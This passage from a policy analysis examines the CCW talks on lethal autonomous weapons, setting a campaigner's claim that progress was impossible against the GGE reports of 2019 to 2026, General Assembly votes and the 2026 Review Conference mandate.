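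Still, complicity implies that these governments knew the talks were making no progress, and Boulanin's account of the same year is that the gap between positions had narrowed. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and led the drafting of a text that more than 70 states accepted as a basis for negotiations. It is difficult to call that complicity, even though it did not lead to a negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots itself partly returned to the CCW. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked the parties to agree to negotiate a CCW protocol that November, and said that starting mattered more than the exact forum.

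### What if the parties had voted?

The count of supporters from September 2026 shows roughly how much the consensus rule matters. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 70 of them CCW parties. The treaty had about 128 parties by then. A Dutch minister said that 128 countries had agreed to the group's report that month, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

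| Rule | Needed, out of 128 | Result with 70 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Fails if any of the other 58 objects |
| Simple majority | 65 | Passes with 5 to spare |
| Two thirds | 86 | Fails by 16 |

The two-thirds result assumes that abstentions count against the proposal. If the rule counted only votes for and against, the 70 supporters would win as long as no more than 35 parties voted no. So a simple majority vote would have produced the negotiations Noor wanted, while a two-thirds rule might not have.

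Article 8 allows for a simple majority. The campaign reminded states of this option in August 2026, when it counted 66 supportive parties, one more than necessary. The parties still went to the Review Conference and sought a mandate by consensus.

During that conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. The 98 supported a legally binding instrument, whereas the 70 were ready to negotiate on a particular text, and some of the 76 states in the September list had not yet explicitly supported a binding instrument. News reports from the end of the conference give numbers similar to the 98. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports around 100, and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports nearly 100, with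 128 states taking part. If all 98 were CCW parties, they would have passed the two-thirds mark by 12. Automated Decision Research's total of 130 is broader still, since it covers every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, inside the CCW or not.

### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote. Noor was lobbying for a resolution there in October 2023 when the campaign dismissed him. That December, the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). In 2025 Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of a third.

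On 29 October 2026 the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, approved another resolution by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Committee and full Assembly totals are not strictly comparable, so the small changes over the years mean little. It matters more that the United States and Israel had by 2026 joined Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which voted against the 2024 resolution.

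The 2024 resolution also led to informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which were meant to widen the discussion beyond what the GGE had covered and to include countries that take no part in it. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) concludes that they did both. Officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen from outside the CCW, and several raised human rights questions that the Geneva talks had largely left aside. But New Zealand and Austria had presented the consultations as a complement to the GGE, and the campaign regretted that a small number of states had drastically lowered the resolution's ambition.

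The Assembly has so far produced large majorities and a wider discussion, but no treaty text or decision to negotiate one. Its 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", which sent the question back to the forum where Russia could refuse, as it did about three weeks later. The Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, as it had for the nuclear ban, and no state could have vetoed them. The consensus rule is therefore not the only obstacle. Many of the governments that vote for negotiations still seem unwilling to begin them without Russia and the United States.

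## How well does his verdict on the group's reports hold up?

Noor condemned both what the forum produced and how it met. The GGE's official texts support most of what he said about the reports of his time. The reports became more substantial after he left, but they are still not law.

### The guiding principles of 2019

When Noor arrived, the group's main achievement was its eleven guiding principles. Ten dated from 2018, including one on human responsibility for decisions to use the weapons. The group added only one in 2019, as Article 36 (2019) pointed out. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019), the new principle was that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law.

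The principles are not binding. Acheson (2019) reported in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* that the parties adopted them in November 2019 as material for later work and told the group to use them as a basis for recommendations. France and Germany then presented the same list as part of a political declaration, but this gave it no more force.

The phrase "human-machine interaction" was a concession to the United States, France, Russia and Britain, which had objected to every reference to human control and did not want one in the new principle, according to Reaching Critical Will. When Noor told delegates in 2020 that this principle was a solid basis for collective action, he was relying on wording that these governments could accept because it left out control. A state could follow the principle with a weapon that someone merely switches on, as long as its use was lawful. Still,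 Noor was not alone in seeing some value in the principle, since the ICRC (2019) had also welcomed its addition.

### What disappeared in July 2022

On the last day of the July 2022 session, the chair cut the sections on prohibitions and regulations and, by Noor's account, a reference to the risks of autonomous weapons that delegations had already agreed on.

Noor was right when he wrote that the group's report contained no prohibitions, regulations or other measures. The report the United Nations published has three short paragraphs of substance. One lists the options that delegations had discussed, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. Another restates that the right to choose methods of warfare is not unlimited. The third says that states are responsible for their wrongful acts, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. Russia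 had held up the March session, but the report records only that the group met "in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March, without giving a reason.

Noor was less careful about the proposals behind the draft and understated the disagreement about their substance. In his signed article for Stop Killer Robots, he claimed that every proposal except Russia's recommended both prohibitions and regulations. But the options in the official report include a non-binding instrument and greater clarity about existing law, and the American-led group had proposed voluntary good practices.

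### The report of May 2023

The chair, Damico, tried again in 2023. His draft, the UN's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), had eleven paragraphs of substantive conclusions, and 52 states supported it in a joint statement. The adopted version, the UN's *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), has four such paragraphs.

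The draft characterised the weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. The adopted report has no such description, only a sentence saying that any characterisation should allow for future technology. Stop Killer Robots was right to complain that after ten years the group still had no working characterisation, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) likewise concluded that the scope of the whole report remained unsettled. The best defence of the omission is that a definition chosen too early might become outdated or cover equipment that nobody wants to restrict. However, new technology would not have made Damico's wording obsolete, because it described what a weapon does, not the technology inside it.

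The group agreed that control over these weapons is necessary to comply with international law. The campaign acknowledged this but objected that the report did not explain what control requires. Damico's draft had said that systems should be sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Most delegations supported this, according to the ICRC, but the report included none of these requirements. In the report's defence, the four governments that had refused any mention of human control in 2019 now accepted that control was needed. This was a real but small concession, because the agreed sentence does not specify that a *human* must have the control.

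The adopted limits on use were the most useful part. States should, "where necessary", limit a system's types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale of operation, and train its operators. The campaign said that leaving the choice to states arguably weakened existing law. This seems wrong, because the same paragraph begins by requiring states to meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life, and the limits add to that duty.

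Acheson made the better criticism, that such caveats turn commitments into suggestions. Damico's draft was not very strict either, since it called for "possible measures, where appropriate". The ICRC considered the adopted limits important but too general to constrain anyone without more detail. It wanted armed forces to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present.

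### Is the prohibition a "meaningless tautology"?

In the adopted report, states agreed not to use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". The campaign called this "a meaningless tautology" in an article with no byline. Poulson names Noor as the author of the criticism, so the phrase is probably his.

The criticism is logically correct. If a weapon has no lawful use, humanitarian law already forbids every use of it, so the new rule forbids nothing more. The ICRC also found that the rule "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", and Article 36 called it circular.

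The 2023 prohibition also misses the harder cases. Suppose a weapon fires at anyone it detects and cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Existing law forbids using it in a city, but an army might be able to use it lawfully in a desert where only enemy soldiers are present. Because the weapon has one lawful use, the prohibition does not cover it anywhere, and gives commanders no guidance on where they may use it.

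Damico's draft handled this case better. It ruled out using a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and control "as required by international humanitarian law in the circumstances of their use". A commander could at least ask whether that was true in a particular city on a particular day. But the draft's rule also depended on what the law already required, so the campaign's criticism partly applies to a text it had praised. The draft did not ban targeting people either, which was half of what Noor wanted to prohibit.

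Opponents had one serious reason for caution about banning unpredictable weapons outright. Several states argued that predictability often depends on context, which made it debatable as a criterion for prohibition (SIPRI, 2023). This is a good argument against banning a whole design, but a weaker one against Damico's rule, which already took account of the circumstances.

Another gap was that the prohibition covered only use. Acheson complained that a state did not have to give up a weapon that its legal review found unlawful. This is half right. The state could not use a weapon that has no lawful use, but the report did not prohibit developing one.

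"Meaningless" is a little too strong, though. The prohibition added nothing to the law, but the report set out a structure of prohibitions and limits that later drafts could fill in. Russia, the United States, India and Israel all took part in the session and accepted that structure, and the report could not have been adopted if they had objected. The ICRC thought the structure could form the basis for new rules.

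### The rolling text and the report of September 2026

From 2024, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed the next draft as a rolling text, which he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recorded only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) summarised the report in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), and Human Rights Watch described what was missing from it.

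| Item | May 2023 report | December 2025 rolling text | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | None | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Similar, but excludes cases where a person decides the specific target and the timing |
| Prohibition | No use of weapons that have no lawful use | Also no use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects, as humanitarian law requires | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law; no ban on unpredictable weapons |
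| Human control | Control is necessary | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a list of measures | Human judgement and control are necessary; nothing on predictability or traceability |
| Limits on use | Targets, duration, area and scale, "where necessary" | The same kinds of limit, plus the number of engagements, a defined perimeter and deactivation | Appropriate limits on targets, duration, area and scale; deactivation where possible |

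The rolling text went well beyond the 2023 report. Under it, for example, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. They were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This provision addressed the ICRC's complaint that the 2023 prohibition covered only use.

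Even so, Human Rights Watch found that the first five paragraphs on prohibitions and duties largely repeated existing law. It asked for a ban on weapons that target people and another on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), Lauren Barnard objected to the testing provisions on practical grounds, warning that realistic simulations could indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems would behave. If so, an army could test a complex weapon as the text recommended and still not know what it would do in combat.

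Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others then weakened the final report by removing references to design and development, ethical considerations and international law beyond humanitarian law. The December text contained all three, so comparing it with the final report supports the account of what was removed, but doesn't show which governments insisted on the cuts.

Human Rights Watch also listed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the words removed. But these words were already missing in December, and participants in an informal consultation in January asked for some of them back, according to Reaching Critical Will. Either the words were put back in a later draft and removed again, or Human Rights Watch was comparing the report with an older version.

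The lack of a characterisation is the one gap from 2023 that has clearly closed. The scope of the characterisation still matters, and in a United Nations transcript of the drafting, one delegation warned against narrowing it because later provisions depended on it. The gap on control has partly closed. The group now says that judgement and control must be human, and lists measures such as a responsible chain of command, but it still omits the qualities that would let a person understand and foresee a weapon's behaviour. The limits on use are somewhat fuller than in 2023 but still flexible.

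The prohibition has changed least. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had confirmed only general principles of humanitarian law. The final text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite broad support for one. The ICRC (2026) still wanted a ban on weapons that target people directly. So the main criticism of the 2023 prohibition still applies to the 2026 report.

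### The Seventh Review Conference

The campaign went into the Review Conference of November 2026 asking for a CCW mandate to negotiate a treaty, a request Noor had given up on four years earlier. Stop Killer Robots (2026) called the conference an "inflection point" for turning common understandings into action. The campaign wanted negotiations to finish within a year. Løvold reported that it called a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or one with no specified outcome, "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

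Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate for negotiations on 23 October. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a faster schedule. The United States argued for a non-binding instrument because states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

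| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of unspecified legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

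The adopted mandate has Schialer's deadline and the American number of days. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the conference's final document, the group must produce by consensus an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report to the parties in 2028 is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol, so the conference postponed the main dispute. The conference also endorsed the elements from September, but failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure.

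*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quoted the campaign as saying that the "watered-down mandate" did not chart a clear path towards a binding instrument. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. Switzerland's foreign ministry was more positive, speaking of "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over the conference. Thöni expected the next stage to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That resembles Noor's two-part treaty, but the mandate does not guarantee that the result will be binding.

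By the campaign's standard, states should have rejected this mandate because it doesn't specify a protocol or any other legal outcome. But they accepted it, as they had the reports of 2022 and 2023.

### Was progress "impossible"?

Noor's claim of July 2022 was too sweeping if "progress" includes agreement on substance. That month the group could not agree on any measure specific to autonomous weapons. Four years later it had adopted by consensus a characterisation of these weapons, a statement on human judgement and control, and a list of practical limits. Noor softened his view in a 2023 interview with RSIL, where he acknowledged that the forum had enabled detailed policy discussion.

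The group's mandate has advanced too. In 2021 the parties told it to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". In May 2023 Damico's draft recommended that the group develop "a single set of measures", but the adopted report left the next mandate to the parties' November meeting. Acheson predicted that the new mandate would be more or less the same as before. Instead, the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), which produced the rolling text. The 2026 mandate moves from elements to the instrument itself. These steps are small, but Russia didn't block any of them, although it could have.

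However, Noor was mainly concerned with prohibitions and regulations that would bind states, and his verdict on those has held up much better. The CCW has not produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons or a mandate to negotiate one. States also removed some of the most demanding language from the reports of 2022, 2023 and 2026 before adopting them. He would have expected this from a forum where even the least willing party has to accept every sentence.

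Still, four more years without a treaty do not prove that one is impossible. The group could recommend a binding protocol in 2028, and Noor would have been wrong if the parties adopted it. If they adopted a voluntary text instead, he would have been right about the law, but the forum would have achieved more than he expected. A voluntary text looks more likely for now, because the recommendation also needs consensus and the United States has said it wants a non-binding instrument.
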